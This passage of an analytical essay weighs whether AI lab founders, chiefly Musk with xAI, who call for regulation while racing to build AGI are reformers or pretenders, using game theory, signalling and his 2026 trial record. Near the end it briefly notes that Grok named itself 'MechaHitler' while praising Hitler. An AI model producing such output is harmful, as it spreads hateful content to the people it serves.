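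Now suppose the founder overrates himself. He believes the risk would be 5 per cent if he led, when it would really be 10. By his estimate the total risk is 19.45 per cent, so he founds the laboratory, thinking he is making the world a little safer. He is mistaken, because with these figures entering does harm if his true risk is above about 8.7 per cent. His error is a plausible one. If he is no more careful than his rivals were before he entered, and his own risk is 20 per cent, the total rises to 21.7 per cent.

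Overrating his chance of success, as founders tend to do, has the same effect. If he thinks he has a 25 per cent chance of leading, the total comes to 19 per cent and entering looks like a clear improvement.

The 10 per cent should describe the laboratory as it would be after overtaking everyone else, which may not be the laboratory its founder has in mind when he starts. Someone who begins several years behind can take the lead by being much better than his rivals or by skipping precautions that they take. If he skips precautions, he won't be the careful leader in the calculation.

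This does not prove that xAI made the world more dangerous. If its entry added only half a point to its rivals' risk, a founder with these prospects would have done some good. But the answer depends on differences of a point or two, which no one can measure, and the founder making the estimate has strong reasons to want it to favour him.

### Why the optimists are the ones who enter

The trouble gets worse when many people make the same calculation. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several well-meaning people can each take some action alone, and each judges separately whether it would do good. They all make honest mistakes, some overestimating the benefit and others underestimating it. If one person acting is enough to bring about the result, the most optimistic person's judgment determines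 whether it happens.

Suppose that founding another laboratory would do harm, and that anyone who considers it has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. One person considering it will probably decide against it. If ten people consider it independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent, and with twenty it is 88 per cent, even if none of them is greedy or careless.

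The curse also means that the people who found laboratories are not a fair sample of those who considered it. They are the ones most confident in their own safety or least confident in everyone else's. Some of them may be right. But if a founder notices that many informed people had the money or skill to start a laboratory and decided it was too dangerous, he should treat their decisions as evidence about his own. Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position give some weight to what the others think, for instance by acting only if most of them agree.

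Rendall and colleagues apply the curse to the later decision to build a dangerous system, where the least cautious developer may decide for everyone. Tan also uses the term for the way each player hurries to get ahead of a rival he considers less safe. Strictly, that is a different problem, because the curse comes from many people making separate errors, whereas Tan's players would hurry even if there were only two of them and one really was safer.

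Founding a laboratory isn't a perfect example of the curse either. In the simplest version, the second person to act adds nothing because the first has already done it, but each new laboratory has an additional effect. This makes the problem worse in one way, because after one founder makes the mistake, others can still make it. They may even have more reason to, since every new laboratory gives somebody else a rival to distrust.

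The curse has a useful opposite, in that one optimist can also do great good. Rendall and colleagues point out that if one country works out how to make advanced AI safe and shares the method, the others will probably adopt it, because none of them wants its rivals to lose control of such a system. The same should be true of companies. But this supports funding safety research and publishing the results, which a rich man can do without joining the race to build AGI. A founder would also have to argue that the research requires a frontier model of his own. That is sometimes true, because researchers learn most from the systems they are trying to make safe.

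### Did worry about safety produce rival after rival?

The history of the industry seems to support the critics. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) complains that people who warn that AI could cause human extinction are also among the industry's biggest champions, and names DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the companies driving the race. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues in more detail that two decades of warnings have brought about what the people giving them wanted to prevent.

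Landau-Taylor begins with DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, funded an institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up to study the dangers of AI, and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Another early investor, Jaan Tallinn, was a major donor to the same circle. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever then signed an open letter about AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter. Within months, both helped found OpenAI.

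The founders of OpenAI also used the replaceability argument almost from the start. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public through their lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. Four years later Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI over safety concerns to found Anthropic, which soon received $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive was a leading donor to the same causes.

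Landau-Taylor's account can be extended to xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Musk said he founded xAI in 2023 because a pause was unrealistic and he wanted to grow AI in a good way. Sutskever, who had also left OpenAI, helped found Safe Superintelligence in 2024, a company that says it will build only safe superintelligence. Both men had earlier helped start OpenAI because of fears about AI.

The claim that worry about safety motivated the founders is fairly strong, at least if one believes what they said. They also had other reasons, such as money, ambition and personal quarrels, and a founder who wants to beat a rival can respectably say he fears the rival will be careless. Many serious competitors, including Meta and the French company Mistral, entered the race for reasons other than fear that AI would kill everyone, and Aidan Gomez of Cohere thinks the whole subject is a waste of time.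 Worry about safety therefore helps to explain why several of the leading laboratories were founded, but it doesn't explain the race as a whole.

Landau-Taylor says he foresaw this result. In 2013 he asked two leading figures in Yudkowsky's circle why they expected their campaign to help, when it might inspire people to speed up the research they feared. He recalls that both knew the argument and thought it entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the risks. This is one man's memory of private conversations, and he had been on the edge of that community himself. If he remembers correctly, though, its leaders can't say that the result was unforeseeable.

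Landau-Taylor complains that the people who wanted AI to slow down have sped it up, and so have failed by their own standards. His complaint doesn't support the claim that these laboratories made the world more dangerous, because he sees no good reason to think that superintelligence is coming soon. If he did, he would want it sooner, because he believes that American institutions are getting worse and would handle it less well later.

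His critics mostly dispute that view of delay. In a discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that people who want to slow AI down usually hope to gain time for technical research on safety, not for better government. Institutions can decay, but technical knowledge tends to accumulate. This is a good answer to Landau-Taylor's argument about timing, although someone else in the discussion doubted that even a hundred years of work would be enough to solve the technical problems. A commenter on the essay at the Effective Altruism Forum made a more practical point. If AI is dangerous, there will probably be smaller accidents first, and slower progress would leave more time to learn from them. (Tan is less hopeful, and thinks that such accidents won't slow the race unless they lead governments to change the payoffs.)

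These replies don't dispute the history, and they make it look worse, because if time for research is so valuable, it matters more that the movement's own members may have used it up. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion doubted that there could ever have been a single plan for AI safety, since more and more people were reacting to AI in their own ways. That partly excuses the movement as a whole, but it also fits the conditions for the unilateralist's curse, in which people share a concern, judge separately, and the boldest act.

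The most important reply is that the money would have come anyway. In 2012, before most of these events, Google, Microsoft and Baidu were bidding against one another for a tiny company that Geoffrey Hinton had formed with two students, one of them Sutskever. Researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017. AI was starting to make money, computing power was getting cheaper, and some of the world's richest companies had noticed. On this view, if DeepMind and OpenAI had not been founded, similar laboratories would have appeared within a few years, perhaps with founders who had never thought about safety.

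That reply is probably right that the race would have happened anyway, but it is much weaker on when the race would have started. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT but had not released it widely. It announced a public rival, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's entry seems to have quickly changed what an established and richer competitor was willing to do, and the calculation above depends on that effect. The reply also addresses only money, while Landau-Taylor says that the safety movement supplied people as well. From 2015 its leaders invited AI laboratories to speak and recruit at its conferences, and good researchers were harder to find than investors.

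When Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the race to build AGI was already under way. ChatGPT had been out for months and investors were eager to fund its competitors, so he can't have brought the race forward by years, as the founders of OpenAI may have done. But he also can't say that the world needed xAI as an alternative to Google, since it already had OpenAI, which he had helped to found for that purpose, and Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI because they thought they could be more careful.

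## How can an outsider tell a strategy for reform from a pretence?

An outsider can't see a founder's motives. A founder who wants a law and one who only wants to look responsible may both build AGI and tell reporters that governments should regulate it. Critch wrote his post on reformative hypocrisy partly to help people tell such founders apart, because he thinks critics who treat them all alike give none of them a reason to be honest.

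### Critch's classification

Critch imagines several laboratories. All of them say that governments should regulate AGI or forbid it, but they behave differently:

- **No hypocrisy.** The laboratory says that nobody should build AGI without regulation. There is no regulation, so it doesn't build AGI.
- **Reformative hypocrisy.** The laboratory says the same but openly builds AGI. It also calls for regulation, and makes a lot of money, which it says helps to prove that AGI is powerful and needs rules.
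- **Erosive hypocrisy.** The laboratory openly builds AGI, calls regulation hopeless and does nothing to support it.
- **Dishonest hypocrisy, by feigning abstinence.** The laboratory condemns AGI and secretly builds it.
- **Dishonest hypocrisy, by feigning opposition.** The laboratory openly builds AGI and says that it wants regulation, while covertly trying to confuse and subvert the people working on it.

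Critch ranks reformative hypocrisy above erosive hypocrisy, and both dishonest kinds below those two. He says many people would credit the laboratory that abstains with very high integrity, but he doesn't clearly rank it first because he thinks building and campaigning can sometimes do more good.

Critch also warns that bad kinds of hypocrisy can pass as the reformative kind for long periods. For example, a laboratory might keep promising to admit that its position is hypocritical and never do it. He would then call it dishonest, but an observer could not have known this when the promise was new. If the laboratory eventually admitted its hypocrisy and called for reform, he would give it credit for that.

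### Is any of this hypocrisy?

Several readers of the post objected to the name. One said that none of Critch's examples was hypocrisy, just as it isn't hypocritical to campaign for higher taxes without donating money to the government. This reader also thought the abstaining laboratory was reasoning badly, because "the law should forbid this" doesn't imply "I shouldn't do it". Another pointed out that people often play a game while also arguing about its rules, and that the best moves in the two activities may look like opposites.

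These readers are right about the reformative laboratory, since a founder in a prisoner's dilemma can consistently build AGI and vote for a penalty on building it. Critch partly agrees, saying that reformative hypocrisy arguably shouldn't be called hypocrisy. But the objection doesn't hold in every case. A laboratory that condemns AGI in public and builds it in secret is hypocritical by the oldest definition of the word, and so is one that praises a bill while sabotaging it.

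Another commenter disputed the ranking, finding holier-than-thou sanctimony more loathsome than plain deception. Critch could answer that he ranks laboratories by their effect on humanity's chances, and that secretly sabotaging a law probably does more damage than preaching. But the comment does expose a gap in his categories. Suppose a founder openly builds AGI, campaigns for regulation and is indignant at his rivals for building it too. Critch would have to call him reformative, while on Fritz and Miller's account he is a hypocrite with no standing to scold his rivals, because he blames them for what he excuses in himself.

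### Six tests

Critch's categories depend on facts that an outsider can look for. Together with Hobbes's demand that a person be willing to stop when others do, they suggest six questions to ask about a founder who has called for restraint:

1. Did he disclose his own laboratory when he made the call?
2. Did he make a serious attempt at reform before he competed?
3. Has he backed binding rules that would cost his own firm something?
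4. Has he said what others must do for him to stop, in terms that an outsider can check?
5. Do his lobbyists ask in private for what he asks for in public?
6. Did he stop when his condition was met?

Disclosing his interests counts in a founder's favour because listeners can then take them into account. Two heads of AI companies disclosed theirs by signing the pause letter under their company titles. If the public instead learns about the laboratory from a reporter or a company register, that suggests the founder was only pretending to hold back from building AGI, though start-ups also have ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as keeping rivals from hiring the people they want.

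Someone who seriously attempts reform spends time or money on it, makes a definite proposal and keeps trying after the first refusal. A single signature is weak evidence of a serious attempt. A founder who began his campaign only after founding the laboratory can't claim that he is competing because reform failed. He could still be a reformer in Critch's sense, because a reformative laboratory builds and campaigns at the same time.

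One reader asked Critch what regulations a laboratory could call for if nobody knows how to make AGI safe. It could call for a ceiling on training, as the pause letter did, or for compulsory testing, since neither requires a finished theory of safety. But the question is still worth asking any founder who keeps calling for "regulation" without saying which regulations.

The best evidence that a founder wants binding rules is his support for a particular bill that carries penalties, given while its passage is still in doubt. It counts against him if he praises the idea of a law but opposes each actual bill, or if he supports only rules that apply to others. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Google, Microsoft and others asked the European Union to regulate companies further down the supply chain rather than the providers of general-purpose models,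 such as themselves.

A conditional commitment, which is a promise to stop or hold back if specified others do the same, is useful as evidence only if an outsider can tell when the others have done their part. Nobody could tell when the condition in "We will stop when the industry is ready to act responsibly" had been met. AI companies have often made promises this vague. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that only the commitment on public reporting gave the public a way to check what the companies had done. It also criticised vague wording such as "protect children".

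The question about lobbying is meant to detect feigned opposition, and it is the hardest for an outsider to answer. In June 2026 an American executive order asked AI companies to voluntarily submit their models for 30 days of safety testing before release. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the period was reportedly 90 days until lobbying shortened it. A company could publicly welcome such an order after privately lobbying for the shorter period, and anyone who read only its press releases would think it supported testing.

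The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* worried about this kind of influence. Their main fears were that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss, which leaves few public traces. AIAL's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* searched 100 articles about four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate influence. These press reports can only show the influence that journalists noticed.

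The last question, whether he stopped, would settle most arguments if it ever arose. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models developers who can agree in advance to play safe, with the agreement taking effect only if all parties join. Some players keep the agreement but take risks whenever there isn't one. Others join only to exploit people who trust it. These two types differ in what they do once an agreement is in force, so until there is one, a founder's decision to keep building is very weak evidence of which type he is.

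An outsider may therefore have to look at whether the founder kept smaller promises when they became expensive. But a record of keeping old promises is a weak guide to whether new ones will be kept. CDT (2025), an American digital rights organisation, points out that companies may have stronger reasons to abandon their transparency commitments as their models improve, because delaying a more capable model costs more revenue.

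### Why costly acts are better evidence than statements

A statement is good evidence of a motive only if people without that motive are less likely to make it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how easily a developer can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. Calling for regulation in an interview is among the easiest signals to fake.

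The economist Michael Spence developed the theory of signalling to explain how people who know something can convince others who don't. His research treated education as a signal of productivity in job markets, according to the Nobel Prize's page *A. Michael Spence*. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but if a degree is much harder for less able people to get, it is evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

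The same reasoning applies to founders. Suppose a reformer would pay up to $100 million to be believed, because people's trust would help him get a law passed. A pretender would pay up to $20 million, for the publicity. Both will give a free interview, so an outsider can't use it to tell them apart. If the only convincing act costs $50 million, the reformer will do it and the pretender won't. The price has to fall between the two figures, because both would pay $10 million and neither would pay $200 million.

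There are several ways to bear such a cost. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies them by when the sender pays and whether the amount depends on what he does later. Quek writes about states, but each mechanism has an equivalent for a laboratory:

| | The cost is the same whatever he does later | The cost depends on what he does later |
|---|---|---|
| **He pays now** | Sunk cost: he spends a fortune campaigning for a law | Reducible cost: he hands over a deposit and recovers it if he keeps his word |
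| **He pays later** | Installment cost: he binds himself to fund outside inspectors for ten years | Tied hands: he makes a public promise that would disgrace him if he broke it |

In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low. The other three kinds of cost made little difference until they were high. The experiments tested what people find convincing, which isn't always what they should, and the signals concerned international politics. But the results suggest that a founder who wants people to believe him should offer more than a gesture that requires little of him.

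Sunk costs have a more serious weakness. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States might convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them. They argue that spending money now would prove little, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one does. An aggressive state would spend the money too, then attack once it was strong enough.

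A founder might do the same. A pretender who plans to break away from his rivals later might value trust at $150 million in the example above, if it would bring him staff, lenient regulators and hesitant rivals. He would then pay anything that the reformer would pay. A cost that falls on him only if he breaks his word, such as a forfeited deposit, would deter him only if it exceeded what he expects to gain by breaking it. A founder who believes that AGI will be worth trillions would therefore have to put down a very large deposit.

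A founder's support for a binding law is better evidence of sincerity than an equally expensive donation. He loses the donated money whatever he does next, whereas the law, if it passes, could punish him for cutting corners later. A pretender therefore has good reason not to support it. The evidence is much weaker if everyone knows that the bill will fail, because endorsing it then carries almost no risk.

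### When a law is good for business

Supporting regulation is sometimes profitable for a company. In 2009 the US Congress debated whether to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Smaller cigarette makers fought the bill, while Philip Morris, the largest, was its loudest supporter. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after the company's main brand.

The economists Macedoni and Weinberger think Philip Morris was following a general pattern. A rule that makes every company spend $500,000 on lawyers can bankrupt one with $2 million in revenue but barely affect a very large one. Some small companies close, and the large ones pick up their customers. Macedoni and Weinberger used machine learning to classify more than 20,000 American lobbying reports by whether the company wanted stricter rules. A company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely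 to support stricter rules than one at the 25th with the same amount of capital.

Their explanation depends on the type of cost. On their account, companies of all sizes would oppose a tax on each cigarette, because it grows with sales. The data fit this account, since the link between size and support was strongest where compliance costs were mostly fixed. The link remained after Macedoni and Weinberger allowed for other motives, such as a wish to shape the rules or to look responsible. But a correlation across thousands of reports can't show why a particular company supported a particular law. Their work also shows that the lobbying question is hard to answer, because companies must report what they lobbied on but often don't make clear which side they took.

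Salop and Scheffman (1983) observe in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a compulsory product standard may shut out competitors while costing the dominant company almost nothing. The dominant company can benefit even if its competitors stay in business. If a rule adds $1 to its average cost but raises its rivals' costs enough to push the market price up by $3, it earns $2 more on each unit it sells, provided that its sales don't fall.

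So an outsider should ask how much a law would hurt the founder's firm overall, given that it would also hurt the firm's rivals. A leading laboratory may gain from licences, audits and long reports that a start-up can't afford. A newcomer may prefer a ceiling like the pause letter's, which restricts the leaders first. *Certified Safe* (2024) discusses a scheme that would require developers to get approval for new models, and accepts that it could burden small firms. But if the scheme covered only the largest projects of the largest firms, few small firms would have to comply, and it would be harder to accuse a large laboratory of supporting it to crush them.

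A founder's support for a law that would profit his company is poor evidence that he is worried about safety, because he would have offered it even if he weren't. The support may still be sincere, as Philip Morris's was for the tobacco bill, and a law can be good even if its supporters have selfish motives. In 1988 the chemical company DuPont dropped its opposition to limits on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, and called for a complete phase-out. Some people suspect that it hoped to win the market for substitutes, but its change of position helped to get rid of the gases.

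### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much these observations should change someone's mind. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a founder is a reformer or a pretender. She then learns that he didn't disclose his laboratory when he called for a pause. She estimates that a reformer would have kept quiet with probability 0.2 and a pretender with probability 0.7. These figures are invented. The chance that he is a reformer is now:

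(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 22%

Later he backs a bill that would be costly for his own firm. She thinks that a reformer would do this with probability 0.7 and a pretender with probability 0.2, so the chance becomes:

(0.222 × 0.7) / (0.222 × 0.7 + 0.778 × 0.2) ≈ 50%

The two observations are equally strong but point in opposite directions, so her estimate is back where it started. If he had given another speech in favour of regulation instead, which a reformer might do with probability 0.95 and a pretender with probability 0.9, her estimate would have risen only from 22 to 23 per cent. If the bill would have hurt his rivals more than his own firm, a pretender would have backed it with probability 0.6, and her estimate should have risen only to 25 per cent.

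The calculation assumes that the two observations are independent once the founder's motive is known. A pretender who hid his laboratory would then be as likely to back the bill as one who didn't, and the same goes for reformers. This may be false, because a pretender whose secret has come out might back a bill to repair his reputation. If that raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 for pretenders who had hidden their laboratories, the final figure would be 33 per cent instead of 50.

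The outsider's estimates may also be biased. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* proposes that people usually accuse others of hypocrisy to reject a message that threatens them. Someone who dislikes AI regulation or the founder can easily persuade herself that no reformer would ever have kept quiet. She would do better to write down her estimates before she looks at his record, and to ask whether she would use the same ones for a founder she admired.

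A founder may also have mixed motives. He may fear AGI and want a law, but also want to beat his rivals. Suppose the outsider gives each of the three types a starting chance of one third, and thinks that such a founder would hide his laboratory with probability 0.5 and back the bill with probability 0.5. Both observations together then have a probability of 0.25 for the mixed type and 0.14 for each of the others. The chance that his motives are mixed rises to 47 per cent, and the chances of the other two types fall to 26 per cent each. The conflicting evidence, which seemed to cancel out when there were only two types, now favours mixed motives.

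## How does Musk's record compare with a strategy for reform?

Musk warned about AI for years before he founded xAI, and in 2024 he supported a bill that would have restricted it. He has also gone to court against other AI laws, and former employees say his company neglects safety. Admirers and critics can both find support for their views in this record, so it is fairer to judge all of it by the same six questions.

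Much of the recent evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told his lawyers that Musk, "despite these risks, is creating a company that is in the exact same space". She said this while telling both sides to keep the dangers of AI out of the trial. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jury decided in under two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Neither her remark nor the jury's decision was a finding about his motives.

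Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Josh Achiam, its chief futurist, gave damaging testimony about Musk's early plans. Their accounts are useful, but both men had a lot to gain from giving them because they own valuable stakes in OpenAI.

### Signing without mentioning xAI

Musk did not mention his new company when he signed the pause letter, and at the trial he gave no real reason for leaving it out.

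Musk's recruiting was already in the news, which made the omission less harmful. He doesn't deserve much credit for that, though, because people learned of the project from reporters, not from Musk. The reports also described an early project, but by the time of the letter he had a registered company.

Brockman testified that Musk had wanted secrecy before, when he left OpenAI in February 2018 to develop AGI at Tesla. Musk reportedly told him that he would have to do it in secret because the shareholders wouldn't like it. But Achiam recalls that Musk told a meeting of the whole OpenAI staff that he would be pursuing AGI and competing for the same engineers. So Musk may have meant to hide the project from Tesla's investors, but he didn't hide it from OpenAI.

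Musk was unclear about Tesla again in 2026. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that he told the court Tesla was not pursuing AGI and was just trying to make a car drive itself. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, then showed him a post from March in which he had written that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI. Musk could say that the post was a prediction and his testimony was about the present. But someone who had heard only one of the two statements would be misled about how many of his companies were pursuing AGI.

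Musk's record fits competition better than reform. A reformer who needed his rivals to trust him had a good reason to list X.AI beside his name on the pause letter, as the heads of Stability AI and Conjecture did with their companies. Leaving it out doesn't prove that Musk was only pretending to want a pause, since founders often keep projects quiet for ordinary business reasons.

### Campaigning before 2023

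Musk's record is stronger on whether he tried reform before he competed. In 2014 he called AI probably the biggest threat to human existence, and in January 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on making it safe. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI put civilisation at risk and that they should regulate it before a disaster happened. He suggested that a regulator first learn about the technology and then write rules. He proposed the same order to two congressmen in 2023, so his slow approach that summer was not a new excuse for delay.

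Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports Musk's claim that he also met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. In Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), Musk says the warning had little effect because AI at the time "was not good enough to seem scary smart". Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety, which is a fair question because the story rests heavily on Musk's word. But Musk was already describing his failed campaign years before the trial. In September 2018 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to get people to slow AI down and regulate it, and that nobody had listened.

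These efforts support the defence that Musk went back to competing only after reform had failed. But he was also competing for most of this time. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google. Legum quotes a 2016 email in which Musk worried that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI, as a non-profit, lacked urgency.

In 2017, the year he addressed the governors, Musk was negotiating for control of a planned for-profit arm of OpenAI. Sam Altman testified that Musk first proposed holding 90 per cent of the shares, and later a smaller share that was always a majority. When the other founders asked what would happen if he died, Altman recalled, Musk said that control should perhaps pass to his children. Musk says his control would have shrunk as the company brought in investors and new board members.

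Achiam's testimony about the following February is the most relevant to the pause letter. He said Musk "wanted to race towards AGI" because Musk was very worried that somebody else would get it and do the wrong thing with it. Achiam told him in front of the staff that this sounded reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Brockman remembered Musk saying that catching up mattered most, and that there was no point in the sheep dictating safety if the wolves did not.

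If Musk did say that, he was making much the same point as Hobbes made about keeping promises where nobody else does. It is a good reason to want a law that binds everyone, but it can also be a reason to behave as the others do, and Musk seems to have acted on both at once. His record before 2023 is therefore more serious than his critics usually admit, but it doesn't show that he competed only after reform had failed. It fits both Critch's reformative hypocrisy, which allows building and campaigning at the same time, and ordinary competition by someone who was sincerely afraid of his competitors.

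### Backing a law that would bind xAI

In August 2024 Musk wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, though he called it a tough decision that would upset some people. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report dangerous incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

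The bill would have applied to xAI almost as soon as the company trained a model to rival the leaders'. xAI was then fitting out a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If xAI got 40 per cent of that in practice, the whole cluster could do 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and would pass the bill's threshold after 2.5 million seconds of training, or about 29 days.

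Musk's support for the bill is the best evidence that he wanted reform. The bill carried penalties, OpenAI opposed it, and he backed it while its fate was still in doubt. Critics see a gap in the pause letter that was convenient for xAI, but the bill had no such gap. A law that burdens both companies about equally also does little to help xAI catch up, which counts against the cynical view that Musk was glad to see OpenAI regulated whatever the burden on his own company.

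However, the endorsement was a single post, and the governor vetoed the bill a month later. At the trial, Savitt asked Musk whether he had ever posted about AI regulation. The courtroom dispatch *Musk's broader AI safety commitment or lack thereof comes up* reports that Musk didn't know off the top of his head. He had, and saying so would have helped him. Witnesses forget things under hostile questioning, but someone who had made the bill his cause would probably have remembered the post.

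Musk's political spending that year suggests other priorities. He spent more than $250 million helping Donald Trump win the presidency, although the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. That order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Musk had many reasons for supporting Trump that had nothing to do with AI, and supporting a candidate doesn't mean agreeing with all his policies. Still, Musk did far more for a campaign that wanted less AI regulation than for SB 1047, which he supported in one post.

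He then spent the first months of 2025 working in Trump's administration, with better access to the president than almost any campaigner has. Savitt asked whether Musk had talked to Trump about AI safety, noting that David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, is an old colleague of Musk's from PayPal. Anyone defending Musk as a reformer should be able to say what he did with that access.

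### One standard for OpenAI and another for xAI

Musk was much stricter with OpenAI at the trial than he has been with his own company. Axios reports that Musk argued the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to profit from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Savitt asked whether for-profit AI companies create a safety risk and whether xAI has that problem, and Musk answered yes to both.

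Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, argued to the jury that Musk would have set up xAI as an open-source non-profit if he really believed that AGI is safe only in the hands of one. Her colleague Savitt had already asked Musk why he hadn't founded another non-profit in the eight years since he left OpenAI. Musk answered that OpenAI was supposed to be his non-profit, "but they stole it".

The objection doesn't answer all of Musk's complaint. He accuses OpenAI of breaking a promise to be a charity, which xAI never made, so he can object to the broken promise without condemning every company that makes a profit. But this doesn't support his claim about safety, because if the profit motive makes AI dangerous, it does so whether or not a company promised to be a charity.

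Openness raises a similar problem. Musk has attacked OpenAI for keeping its technology closed. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports that when Musk was asked whether xAI had released the advanced versions of Grok as open source, he said, "No, but it will." Savitt also produced an old email in which Musk replied "yup" to the suggestion that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced.

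On Fritz and Miller's account of hypocrisy, this is more worrying than the pause letter, because Musk blames a rival for something he does himself. He admitted the risk at xAI when a lawyer pressed him, but he didn't suggest that he was wrong to take it.

### When would he stop?

A founder who is competing only because others won't stop should be able to say what would make him stop. Musk has said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but in his best-known statements on the subject he doesn't say which laboratories would have to pause with him, for how long, or how anyone would check that they had.

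Musk has made a more definite offer on another matter. In February 2025 he led a group that bid $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, a bid that later came up at the trial, according to AI Law Wiki. His lawyers told the court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI's board gave up its plan to become a for-profit company. OpenAI could have met that condition, and everyone would have known if it had. Musk could have made a similar offer about training larger models.

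Such an offer might be worth less now than it was a few years ago. Krietzberg reports that downloads of Grok fell by more than half from a peak of 20 million in January 2026. A survey of 260,000 Americans found that 0.174 per cent paid for Grok, compared with 6 per cent for ChatGPT. Rivals won't concede much to remove a competitor they don't fear, though they may still fear Musk's money and data centres.

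In August 2026 Musk gave a reason for racing that hardly leaves room for a condition. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, had just bought Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion. The news site *The Information* reported that when Musk first addressed Cursor's employees, he told them AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), who recounts the report in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, thinks this makes no sense, because it shouldn't matter who builds the technology first if nobody will be able to control it.

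Tan's model of the race makes the objection more precise. If losing control always means disaster, the system has no chance of being safe. Both players then suffer the same loss, but the one who deploys first also pays for deployment, so the winner ends up worse off.

Musk can avoid this conclusion if a system that nobody controls might still be kind to people. He told the jury that developing AI is like raising a child, whom a parent can't fully control but can try to guide with good values. On that view, who develops AI matters a great deal, and his remarks to Cursor's staff make some sense. Landymore, who is openly hostile to Musk, also reported those remarks secondhand from a private meeting, and a fuller version might have included this argument.

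But the argument is a much better reason to win the race than to stop it. If control is bound to fail, a pause can only postpone the failure, unless people use the time to learn how to give AI better values. And a founder who thinks he would give AI the best values has a reason to continue even if he could trust his rivals to stop. Musk's statements on this question are consistent with a wish to compete, and so far they give little support to the idea that he is waiting for others to stop.

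### Lawsuits against AI laws

Critch's charge of feigned opposition depends on secrecy, and Musk's fights with regulators have mostly been public. AI Law Wiki lists two cases that xAI has brought against state attorneys general, *xAI v. Bonta* in California and *xAI v. Weiser* in Colorado. In the first, the company is challenging a law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use to train their models. xAI argues that this would give away its trade secrets. The Colorado dispute is about a law against discrimination by algorithms, which Savitt also raised at the trial, according to *MechaHitler might be a bad look for the AI safety defender*. (The title refers to a name that Grok gave itself in 2025, when it was praising Hitler.)

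In July 2025 xAI said that it would sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. The code helps AI companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. xAI complained that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright rules went too far.

Someone who thinks governments should prevent catastrophes but otherwise leave AI companies alone could consistently support SB 1047, sign the safety chapter and fight the rest. That position differs somewhat from the pause letter, which called for companies to be legally liable for the harm their systems cause, not only for catastrophes. A company that only wanted to keep its costs down and its secrets private would also have brought these lawsuits, but it would have had less reason to support SB 1047. The lawsuits therefore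 fit both a strategy for reform and a competitive motive. They count somewhat against feigned opposition, because xAI brought them in its own name.

### Keeping promises, large and small

The other laboratories haven't stopped, so whether Musk would stop if they did is untested. The next best evidence is whether his company has kept its smaller promises.

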